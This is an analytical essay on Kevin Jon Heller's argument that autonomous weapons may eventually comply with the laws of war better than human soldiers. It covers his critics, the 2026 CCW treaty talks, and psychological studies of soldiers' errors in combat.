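# Kevin Jon Heller on autonomous weapons and the human soldier

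## Heller's work and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Kevin Jon Heller is a scholar of international criminal law, the law under which courts try individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Since 2022 he has also written about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A large coalition of states, lawyers and campaigners wants a treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest. Heller thinks most of the arguments for prohibition rest on a flattering picture of the soldiers these weapons would replace.

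Heller came to the subject from the history and law of war crimes. *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law* (2011) covers the twelve trials that American judges held at Nuremberg after the main trial of the Nazi leaders. Heller has also long written for Opinio Juris, a blog on international law. Heller's 2013 article was about "signature strikes", drone attacks on people whose names the attacker does not know but whose behaviour looks like that of militants. Heller concluded that some were lawful, and that others either broke the laws of war outright or needed evidence about the target that the United States was unlikely to have. The main legal problem with autonomous weapons is also what an attacker must know about a person before killing them.

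When Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* came out in 2022, Heller was a professor at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies and at the Australian National University. He was also advising the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on "International Criminal Law Discourse". The author's note to his 2023 paper, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, lists only the Copenhagen professorship and a post as the Prosecutor's special adviser on war crimes.

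### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Heller takes the definition from a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. It depends on what happens after activation. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person is watching it and can call off the attack, a point the US Department of Defense makes explicit in its own directive. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, is an old and fairly uncontroversial example. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at missiles with no further order.

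A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper falls outside the definition because a crew at a distant ground station picks the target on a video feed and releases the weapon. A "fire and forget" munition is also excluded because, although it steers itself after launch, a person has already chosen its target. The gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, locks it on to a particular tank before firing. Decision-support systems are excluded too, because they only propose targets or supply analysis to people who decide on attacks. The Maven Smart System does this for US forces by combining data from many sensors and marking possible targets.

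These distinctions are less clear than they seem, and some of Heller's own examples are borderline. One is Russia's Lancet drone, which circles a set area and engages a preselected target. If a person has preselected the target, the Lancet is arguably closer to the Javelin than to the Phalanx. Another is Ukraine's Punisher, which attacks with the help of a smaller reconnaissance drone and which Ukraine has used against stationary facilities such as fuel stores. Heller concedes that people normally supervise both drones and that it is unclear whether either has ever operated fully autonomously.

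The same looseness affects the spending figures. Trabucco and Heller put American research on autonomous weapons at $18 billion between 2016 and 2020. A year later, Heller gave the same sum for research on "unmanned systems", a wider category that includes remotely piloted drones. The later description is safer. On use in the field, the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported activists' view that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but have not been widely rolled out.

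### The law, and two kinds of objection to the weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, governs how parties fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns two of its rules. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. For example, a commander may bomb a full ammunition depot knowing that the blast will probably kill someone living next door, but bombing a nearly empty depot next to a crowded block of flats is very likely a crime.

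Trabucco and Heller illustrate what distinction requires with the example of a civilian truck carrying building supplies, parked where enemy forces operate. An object becomes a military objective when it contributes to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. This truck does not, so nobody may attack it. To reach that conclusion, a soldier or a machine has to recognise the object as a vehicle, then as a truck rather than a tank, then as a civilian truck, and finally as one loaded with building supplies rather than something like ammunition. The first three steps depend largely on perception, but the last requires knowing what the truck is carrying.

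It is harder to tell whether a person is a lawful target. In a second example from the same article, a group of women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area from which enemy forces have attacked before. As civilians, they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The attacker therefore has to recognise that the women are wearing ordinary clothes without any fixed military sign, and that they are cutting grass with sickles, not digging positions with rifles within reach. The law also protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, and who may still be in uniform.

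The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of IHL, thinks that armed forces should not use autonomous weapons against people. In the passage that Trabucco and Heller quote, it says that protecting civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters requires humans to make highly contextual assessments of conduct, intent and causality. The roboticist Noel Sharkey is more pessimistic about whether machines could make such judgements. He argues that sensors may be able to detect little more than that something is a human being, that the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and that the common-sense reasoning needed to distinguish civilians from combatants probably cannot be computed.

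Ron Arkin, another roboticist, draws the opposite conclusion from what he calls soldiers' "dismal record". A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire and gather more information even at the risk of being destroyed, where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It does not get angry, hungry or tired. Arkin also expects machines to see better than people do and to combine information from more sources. He thinks they could report violations by the soldiers they serve beside. Arkin argues that if all this held, using such machines could become a moral requirement.

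Sharkey and Arkin disagree about facts, most of which lie in the future. Machine vision has improved so much that Sharkey's pessimism about sensors already looks dated as a general claim, though recognising a person is much easier than recognising an intention to surrender. Arkin's list describes advantages that a well-built machine could have, but is no evidence that any army has built one.

Objections of this sort are consequentialist because they rest on the harm that autonomous weapons would cause. An objection based on civilian harm would no longer hold if a weapon turned out to harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. A deontological objection, by a definition Heller borrows from the philosophers Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, would count against the weapons even if they produced the best outcomes. Heyns held such a view, writing that a machine cannot do justice to the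 gravity of a decision to kill, "even if it may be more accurate than humans".

The distinction affects what Heller has to prove. Evidence of how badly soldiers perform directly answers Sharkey and the Red Cross, but Heyns could accept all of it without changing his position. Trabucco and Heller try to bypass his objection by arguing that if machines ever do comply better, a ban would mean choosing more death over less merely because humans do the killing, which would "hardly be 'ethical'". This restates the disagreement, since deontologists already deny that the number of deaths settles the matter. Heller addresses the deontological arguments one at a time in the 2023 article.

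### The campaign and the treaty talks

A coalition of human rights organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. By 2023 more than 200 civil society groups supported it, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. The campaign wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control, a phrase whose exact meaning is disputed, as well as any autonomous weapon that targets people, even under human control. It objects mainly on ethical grounds, arguing that machines that target people reduce them "to data points". The public seems largely to agree. Trabucco and Heller cite polling in 26 countries in which more than 60 percent of people opposed the use of autonomous weapons.

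Heller has described the position of the United States and the United Kingdom in two incompatible ways. In 2022 Trabucco and Heller listed both, with Israel, Russia and China, as states that were developing the weapons and refused to support a ban. In 2023 Heller counted both among at least seventy states that had heeded the campaign's call, based on a joint statement at the UN General Assembly. The 2022 description fits later American conduct much better.

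Most of the diplomacy takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols, each on a particular category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member countries, according to ABC News, and they decide by consensus, so each has a veto. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and produced a draft that it revised from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than seventy did. On 5 September 2026 the talks produced an agreed text. Geo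 News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The CCW's review conference in November was to decide what to do with the text. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that in October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028.

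The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, although its resolutions do not bind states. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 votes in favour. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for the latest one, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The review conference opened on 16 November, but Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The delegates spent the week in informal meetings and never adopted an agenda. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, asked them for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of one (*98 States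 support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

On 21 November, after a night of talks, the conference agreed to two more years of discussion. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, described the wording to Thalif Deen for *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). States are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The wording omits the verb "negotiate", and according to Rauf, Russia insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign called it a "watered-down mandate".

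States that want binding rules could still negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as others did in the Oslo Process that led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Rauf thinks whether they do depends on how the next two years go. Such a treaty would not bind the states that stay out. Trabucco and Heller argued in 2022 that a ban was impractical because the powers investing in these weapons were exceedingly unlikely to join one, and so far that prediction has held. It has no bearing, however, on whether a ban would be a good thing.

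### Heller's thesis and the order of the texts

Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who doesn't exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on his decisions. Real soldiers make serious errors of perception and judgement, especially under the danger and uncertainty of combat, while sensors and AI keep improving. He concludes that machines will eventually comply with international humanitarian law better than people do, and that using an autonomous weapon is permissible where it can be shown to obey that law at least as well as soldiers.

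Trabucco and Heller first made this argument more tentatively, in *Beyond the Ban*, published in *The Fletcher Forum of World Affairs*. They wrote that it was "at least possible" that machines would come to outperform soldiers, and allowed that soldiers might stay ahead. They called the question empirical and proposed a research programme to settle it. For each rule of IHL, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now, and estimate how far each could improve. They would then map which should do better in each situation, as the answer might well vary.

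By the 2023 article, in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, it had become "only a matter of time". That article is much longer and covers the whole range of objections: that killing requires a human being, that IHL requires human understanding and compassion, and that nobody would answer for a machine's crimes (the accountability gap). The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that weapons which spare a democracy's soldiers make it easier for that democracy to go to war, but he replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. In May 2025 the journal published a symposium on the article, with a reply by Heller.

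## Whether lawful killing in war requires a human

In his 2023 article, Heller takes the deontological objections first, because evidence about soldiers' mistakes cannot answer critics such as Heyns. He then argues that obeying IHL takes much less human understanding than critics suppose, and that soldiers' compassion does too little good to justify keeping human soldiers. If he is right on all three points, the remaining question is the practical one of whether soldiers or machines obey the law better. He thinks a state would even have a duty to use machines if they would spare more civilians than its soldiers would. The First Additional Protocol, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "constant care" to spare the civilian population.

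### Four objections that do not depend on results

Heyns wanted a human being to decide afresh on each use of force. Heller answers that Heyns is treating the weapon as if it were a person. An autonomous weapon applies a rule that people gave it, such as to fire if the camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95 percent and otherwise keep searching. The people who chose the rule and switched the weapon on make the decision to kill.

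The Red Cross makes a version of the objection that avoids this reply. It accepts that a person makes the decision but argues that the decision is too general. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may know that it will attack a certain type of armoured vehicle within a set area over the next few hours, but not which vehicle, where or when. Heller points out that navies have used weapons like this for decades. A helicopter crew that picks up a sonar contact can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which will chase any submarine in range. The CAPTOR, a Cold War deep-water mine, distinguished Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound and fired a torpedo at any Soviet one that came close enough. Infantry do something similar when they shoot at a wood to find out whether anyone is in it, a tactic called reconnaissance by fire.

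Other critics think that killing should weigh on the killer. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that an army that leaves killing to machines no longer bears that moral burden. Heller doubts that soldiers in a firefight think about much except surviving. He adds that drone crews have lower rates of post-traumatic stress than troops in close combat, and quotes one pilot who compared killing people to squashing an ant. This evidence is weak, because the rate of a psychiatric disorder is a poor measure of how seriously people take killing. He argues more convincingly that whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon can feel the burden too.

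A third complaint is that the machine's owner runs no risk. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn hold that honour in war requires a readiness to sacrifice oneself, and the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen argues that a side that sends machines places its own people above the enemy's. Heller replies that avoiding risk is the whole purpose of bombers, long-range missiles and even sniper rifles. He also cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order someone to take an unnecessary risk of death. The political theorist Schwarz and the war ethics specialist Renic, who answered Heller in the 2025 symposium, doubt that many opponents of the weapons hold the view he attacks here.

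Rosert and Sauer, like the campaign, object that a machine violates the dignity of the person it kills by reducing them to a data point. Heller replies that the crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet does the same, as do most drone crews when they carry out signature strikes. Ulgen bases the dignity objection on what victims feel, citing evidence from Yemen about the fear of drones. But people fly those drones, so the fear is not evidence about autonomy, and someone under a falling bomb cannot tell whether a person or a computer released it. Heller suggests that some victims might even prefer a machine, which would kill without racial hatred and probably with a cleaner shot.

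Heller gives much the same answer to each objection, that it would also condemn torpedoes, artillery or high-altitude bombing, which states have used for decades "without significant ethical objection". This works against anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons but keep the others. It does not show that the objections are false, because a consistent critic could condemn high-altitude bombing as well, and many people have. Heller more or less accepts this, saying that nobody can refute a pure deontologist because one either shares the premises or does not. He appeals instead to moderates such as the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who grants that the case for autonomous weapons would be strong if they killed fewer civilians.

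### Whether the weapon only carries out its operators' intent

Schwarz and Renic reject the comparison with older weapons because the systems that worry critics use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics than the sound of a submarine. They also deny that critics mistake machines for people. They object that a machine takes over a role that has always rested on human judgement. A soldier who fires into a wood understands what it means to kill someone, even though he may not know who is there.

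Much depends on how many of the judgements the law requires have already been made by the person launching the weapon. A crew that drops a torpedo on a hostile submarine has made nearly all of them, and the torpedo only has to find the submarine. Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, said the same of weapons used where there are no civilians, because the operator has already distinguished between civilians and combatants by choosing the place. But nobody can determine in advance who in a town will be "taking a direct part in hostilities", so the weapon's software has to classify people as it encounters them.

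The claim that a weapon merely applies its operators' rules is harder to defend for systems that learn. Engineers who train a neural network on labelled images choose the examples and test the results, but they do not write the rule the network ends up with and often cannot say what it is. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, its behaviour may also change after people last checked it. Heyns concluded that a weapon is outside human control to the extent that it responds unpredictably. Heller relies on the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who holds that the machine remains an instrument of its developers and users even if they could not have foreseen what it does.

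Later in the same article, discussing criminal responsibility, Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will inevitably make errors that no human foresaw. Suppose a weapon sent to destroy tanks hits an ambulance because of some quirk in its training data. Its operators wanted to destroy tanks, so it has not given effect to their intentions. The two passages are consistent if the earlier one means only that the weapon is not a second decision-maker. Heller is right about that, even for systems that learn. When the wind carries a shell into a village, the gunner did not intend that either, and nobody thinks the shell decided anything. But Heller also writes that whenever an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, "a human has decided to kill". In the case of the ambulance, no human decided to kill the people inside. Heyns wanted somebody to make a judgement about each use of force, and showing that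 the machine makes no judgement does not meet that demand.

### Uniforms and surrender

Heller's legal argument starts from the fact that IHL mostly classifies people by what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when he is asleep or has no wish to fight. The attacker has to recognise the uniform, which is an object-recognition task. Heller cites a system from a Chinese company, Malong Technologies, that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy, about the human level. Schwarz and Renic object that the figure comes from the company's own material. Heller also cites PatScan, a weapon detector with an accuracy of nearly 95 percent, but this example comes from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls.

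Even if the 95 percent figure is taken at face value, most of the people a detector flags as armed could be unarmed. If it were right 95 percent of the time about armed and unarmed people alike, then in a district of 1,000 people, 20 of them armed, it would correctly flag 19 armed people and wrongly flag 49 unarmed ones. Machine vision has improved since those figures came out, but an accuracy rate from a shop is still weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a battlefield.

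Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, because the signs vary between countries and between kinds of military unit. Heller replies that the law protects only a fighter who "clearly expresses" the intention. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, soldiers do this by laying down their arms and raising their hands, or by ceasing fire and coming out with a white flag. Aircrew waggle their aircraft's wings and, if they can, open the cockpit. A ship ceases fire and lowers its flag. A soldier who wants to surrender but does not show it remains a lawful target, and the law protects one who raises his hands even if the enemy suspects a trick.

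Heller is right about secret intentions, but he presents the law as more definite than it is. The commentary introduces its examples with "in general", and the treaty protects anyone whom an attacker should "in the circumstances" recognise as out of the fight. That could protect a terrified conscript whose gesture is not on any list. The treaty also covers people whose wounds have left them unable to defend themselves. Heller says little about how a machine would recognise an unconscious man, who cannot signal anything.

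Some fighters fake surrender in order to attack, which the law forbids as perfidy. Heller accepts that a machine would struggle to detect this but thinks soldiers do too, since fighters would otherwise have given up the trick long ago. A machine could notice a man reaching for the rifle he had put down and, as Arkin also argued, could risk waiting longer before firing. The trick's survival shows that it sometimes fools soldiers, but not whether it would fool machines more often.

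### The children with toy guns

Critics think human insight matters most when civilians may be taking a direct part in hostilities. Heller again cites Red Cross guidance that direct participation depends on the objective purpose of an act, not on the person's state of mind. A civilian who shoots at soldiers, marks targets or carries ammunition to the front line is a lawful target whatever his reasons. But the guidance calls state of mind "generally" irrelevant, and Heller concedes that there are exceptions.

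Human Rights Watch gave the best-known example in 2012. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. The organisation argued that a soldier would understand the mother's fear and see that the children are playing, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

Heller considers several versions of the case. If the guns look like toys, the attacker only has to tell a toy from a rifle, and he would expect the machine to do better. If the guns look real but the mother shouts something like "put your toys down", the attacker has to understand her words, and a machine that can translate would do better than a soldier who does not speak her language. If the guns look real and she shouts nothing so clear, Heller concedes that the soldier would do better. A machine might identify her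 expression as fear just as reliably, but the soldier would better understand what she was afraid of and would certainly be better at seeing that the children were playing.

In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, his 2025 reply to the symposium, Heller repeats the concession but limits it, adding that a soldier who can read the scene may still misread it when exhausted and afraid. He bases this claim on psychological studies of decisions under stress.

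Heller might also have used Arkin's point here. Heyns observed that a ground robot can move closer to an unknown person and fire only if that person fires first. Such a robot would spare the children without understanding anything about them. It would also act lawfully, since IHL requires an attacker in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian. But armies may not want a robot that always lets the enemy shoot first, and the idea is hard to apply to a drone whose targets cannot shoot back.

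### Proportionality and the "machine logic" of the law

Proportionality is a harder problem for Heller. The attacker has to estimate the military advantage and the civilian harm before comparing them. Armed forces already have methods for estimating civilian harm, which programmers could build into a weapon. Heller concedes a good deal on military advantage. He quotes Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the laws of war and defender of autonomous weapons, who thinks machines are unlikely to be able to assess it robustly in the near future. Heyns's reason is that the value of a target changes as the fighting develops. A bridge may be vital on the day of an offensive but hardly matter a week later.

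The final comparison is harder still because the two sides have no common unit. The legal scholar Elliot Winter has proposed counting both in lives, those the attack would take and those it would save. Heller does not think this always works. A town's water supply, for example, is hard to compare with one tank and its crew of four.

Heller replies that soldiers are no better than machines at judging proportionality. The standard is vague, and many military lawyers doubt that soldiers can apply it. Up to fifteen minutes can pass between the launch of a cruise missile and its impact, while civilians move in and out of the target area. Heller also lists cases where a machine would have little to weigh, such as missile defence, an attack on a submarine, or a target as valuable as Osama bin Laden, for whom only massive civilian harm would be excessive. A more accurate weapon also does less civilian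 harm. His most extreme example is the palm-sized drone in the 2017 campaign film *Slaughterbots*, which kills with three grams of explosive to the forehead. He writes that such a drone, directed at military targets, would always be proportionate because the expected civilian harm would be zero, but that is true only if the drone identifies its targets correctly.

Heller's comparison with soldiers is weak because he has no evidence that compares how well people and machines judge proportionality. People may apply a vague standard badly and still apply it better than a machine that cannot estimate military advantage at all. In his easy cases, a human has already done the weighing, by deciding that killing bin Laden has great military value or that a stretch of sea is empty of civilians. These cases support using autonomous weapons within limits that people have set, for as long as those limits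 stay valid, but they do not support leaving proportionality to the machine in a crowded city.

The symposium's critics object to Heller's whole approach. The legal scholar Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), argues that distinction and proportionality require more than recognising and classifying objects. Schwarz and Renic say that Heller separates the letter of the law from its ethos, and that he favours machines from the outset by describing the law in terms that suit them.

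Heller answers that the law has a "machine logic". It uses paired categories, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, and generally applies them based on visible behaviour. It has to work this way because soldiers can follow simple rules under fire but would break the law far more often if they constantly had to judge other people's states of mind. He adds that Bo's only example, mistaking a pickup truck for a tank, is clearly a failure to recognise an object.

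Heller has the stronger argument about tanks and uniforms. His description of the law does not fit proportionality, since "excessive" is a matter of degree, but he claims only that the law works this way "most of the time". How often it does depends on the war. Heller writes that a target's intent is irrelevant in most combat situations. Heyns thought that most situations called for complicated assessments, because so many armies now fight in cities against people without uniforms. Neither of them counted how often each kind of situation occurs, but Heller is probably right about a war between two regular armies in open country, and Heyns is probably right about a campaign against insurgents in a town.

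### Compassion and the freedom not to shoot

Some critics say that IHL requires compassion. Heller answers that it does not, because it lets a soldier kill enemy fighters at any time until they are *hors de combat*, whatever the soldier feels. He also doubts that compassion protects civilians very well. It has not prevented massacres, and it cannot prevent mistakes, which matter because he cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Critics reply that a soldier can at least refuse an order to kill civilians. Heller thinks that soldiers are far more likely to obey criminal orders than to refuse them, and that engineers could make a weapon unable to attack anyone it classifies as a civilian. But an army whose commanders give criminal orders also controls its weapons' software, so this safeguard depends on the people it is supposed to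 restrain.

The harder case is an enemy whom the law allows a soldier to kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer describes British soldiers at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War who saw a German in the open, too busy enjoying the spring day to notice he was exposed to their fire. They debated whether to shoot him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant was displeased because the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

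Heller sides with the sergeant, because the German was trained to kill and might go on to kill in combat or murder prisoners. He argues that such mercy is militarily harmless only while it is rare, because an army that regularly showed it would lose, perhaps to an aggressor. He also says that nearly 90 percent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it, but his figure, from Vietnam, is for soldiers who shoot at the enemy.

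Schwarz and Renic think it matters in itself that a machine has no conception of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death. They say that IHL developed around flawed human beings who could judge and take responsibility, and that history shows the danger of surrendering individual agency to systematic and anonymous processes. Heller replies that they never explain why machines without this understanding would make war more violent. This is a fair objection to their historical claim, for which they give no examples in the exchange. But it does not answer their moral claim, which is about who may kill and would hold even if machines made war no more violent.

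Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) offer one answer to Heller's question in *Programmed to Obey*. The two international lawyers object to autonomous weapons even on the assumption that the weapons obey IHL as well as soldiers do, or better. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot at a man running along a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky care that Orwell could choose, for whatever reason, so they need not claim that soldiers feel more pity than rage. A weapon that fires whenever the legal conditions are met could use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, all the time, which could make war deadlier even if no one broke a rule.

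In his 2025 reply, Heller says he assumes that compliance with IHL is the best available way to limit suffering in war, though he admits that IHL authorises as much violence as it restrains. If soldiers often use less force than the law allows, a machine could comply with the law as well as they do and still kill more people.

It therefore matters how often soldiers hold back, and Shany and Shereshevsky offer stories about this rather than figures. A commander could also build in some restraint beforehand, for instance by setting a weapon to ignore unarmed soldiers, though nobody would have anticipated the case of the trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that weapons that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, and that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh it. On their view, Heller's machines would still have to do considerably better than soldiers, not just as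 well.

Heller suspects that some critics' real fear is that machines will be better soldiers than humans, because these critics want less violence of every kind, including lawful violence. He takes this fear most seriously when it concerns the decision to go to war. Sharkey argues that citizens care much less about a war abroad when no bodies come home, and Heller thinks this is almost certainly true and even understated. In experiments in two Western countries, Robert Johns and Graeme Davies found that support for military action also fell as foreign civilian deaths rose, so a weapon that spared civilians as well would remove another restraint. Heller still does not think this concern justifies a ban, partly because most modern weapons have had the same effect. A ban would also keep soldiers in danger to discourage their leaders from going to war, and it would bind a country defending itself,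 such as Ukraine, as much as an aggressor. He calls the result a tragedy because it is right to make war more humane and even more right to end it, but the more humane war becomes, the harder it will be to end.

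## How soldiers decide in combat, and certification in place of human control

Heller accepts that a soldier at his best would understand the children with toy guns better than a machine would. But Heller expects the soldier there to be a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, has recently seen a friend die and is terrified of dying himself. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to mistake the mother's fear for anger, or to fire before thinking.

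Heller uses a common distinction in psychology between two kinds of thinking. Type 1 thinking is fast and intuitive and relies on rules of thumb, while Type 2 is slow and deliberate. Soldiers under fire mostly have to use Type 1, which leads to predictable errors that psychologists call cognitive biases. For example, a soldier who has survived an ambush by a man with a rifle under his robes will overestimate the chance that the next man in robes is armed. In one experiment, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to think that a man in a picture had a gun.

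### What the experiments found

Joshua Correll and colleagues (2002) briefly showed people images of Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone, and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot. Participants shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Heller describes the participants as police officers, but *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* cites the experiments as evidence about undergraduates and members of the public.

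The mistake matters because police do somewhat better. When Correll's group compared officers with civilians in 2007, both were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, but only the civilians needed less evidence before shooting a Black man. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* compared police and civilians using Arab and white targets and found a bias in both speed and errors, but mainly because people responded faster and more accurately to Arab men who were armed. *Pulling away from the trigger* found no racial difference in how often people shot the unarmed. An experiment by Kevin Fleming and colleagues gives Heller better evidence about soldiers. In it, American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing.

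Rolf Larsen (2001) studied severely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets. Heller reports that 59 percent of them were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. He gives no figure for rested cadets, so readers cannot tell how much of the obedience came from exhaustion and how much from the habit of following orders.

In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017) tested twenty trained American infantrymen on a live-fire range. Each soldier spent 49 minutes on a tedious computer task one day, responding to every digit except 3, and watched a documentary about trains for the same time on another. After each session, he faced silhouettes that popped up for six-tenths of a second. He was supposed to fire if the white lines on a silhouette formed a T and hold fire if one line was tilted.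 The rate of wrongful shots was 48 percent after the computer task and 32 percent after the film, though the soldiers' aim was no worse after the task.

Heller writes that the error rate "more than doubled (33%)", but it rose by half, from 32 to 48 percent. He also cites, as an earlier study, a finding that 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 percent more likely to shoot wrongly. This looks like the same experiment, since the error rate rose by 16 percentage points. The experiment's design also encouraged soldiers to shoot the wrong targets. They were supposed to shoot eight targets in ten, and a new target appeared about every three seconds, so firing became a habit. That is probably why even the rested soldiers did so badly.

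The most realistic of these experiments tested the effects of fear. In *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), Arne Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Raôul Oudejans showed 36 police officers videos of suspects who either had a gun and fired it or had no gun and surrendered. For half the test, a small cannon could fire plastic bullets at the officers. According to Heller, errors almost doubled when the cannon was on, and the officers shot about one surrendering suspect in five.

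### From the laboratory to the battlefield

These experiments are good evidence that tiredness and fear make people more likely to shoot someone they shouldn't. They are much weaker evidence of how often soldiers do so in war. An officer watching a video has a moment to choose between two options, whereas a soldier can sometimes take cover, wait or ask someone else. But psychologists can't make participants fear for their lives. These differences affect the error rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

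Heller therefore also relies on real incidents. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had tentatively decided that the aircraft was hostile, and he discounted suggestions that it was civilian. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that they had mistaken for a Taliban base. They thought its arches confirmed this because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones, but arches are common in the region. Trabucco and Heller add that friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost.

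So the mistakes that psychologists produce in the laboratory also happen in war. But calculating an error rate also requires the number of correct decisions soldiers made, which no one has counted. For the same reason, the estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq does not show how likely a soldier who sees a civilian is to misidentify them.

Sharkey's answer to soldiers' failings is better training, which Heller thinks is close to hopeless. The US Army studied techniques such as asking soldiers to consider the opposite of what they are about to decide, and concluded that soldiers in combat may not have time for them. A review for Canada's defence department found that teaching people about biases did not reliably help, though telling them they would have to answer for their decisions helped somewhat. In a simulation of naval air defence,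 experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

Some evidence suggests that realistic training can help. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 police officers practise shooting, some against an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges. Before the training, fear worsened everyone's aim, but afterwards it no longer affected the aim of those who had practised under fire. The study measured aim rather than the choice of whom to shoot, so it does not refute Heller. The 2007 comparison of police with civilians did examine that choice, and it suggested that training might explain the officers' better results. Heller is probably right that lectures about bias achieve little, but he has not shown that the same is true of practice under realistic conditions.

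### Comparing soldiers with machines

Trabucco and Heller applied this psychology to two of their examples, the truck carrying building supplies and the women cutting grass. A tank gunner has to look for targets while listening to his commander, so he may not have enough attention left to examine the truck properly. He also expects to see the enemy, which makes him more likely to mistake the truck for a military vehicle.

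The grass-cutting case is a real one from Afghanistan. American soldiers knew that the enemy had attacked in the area before. They mistook the women for men because the women were carrying grass in their headscarves instead of wearing them, and they mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and injured four, aged between six and seventeen.

Trabucco and Heller think a machine would have avoided some of these errors, because it doesn't get tired or expect to see guns just because it is carrying one. They concede that machines are worse at judgement and suggest letting them attack only unquestionably lawful targets. They call their analysis "impressionistic", and they overlook how a machine could have made the same mistake. Software trained on pictures in which Afghan women always wore headscarves might also have classified these women as men. In the truck's case, better eyesight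 would not have revealed what was under a tarpaulin.

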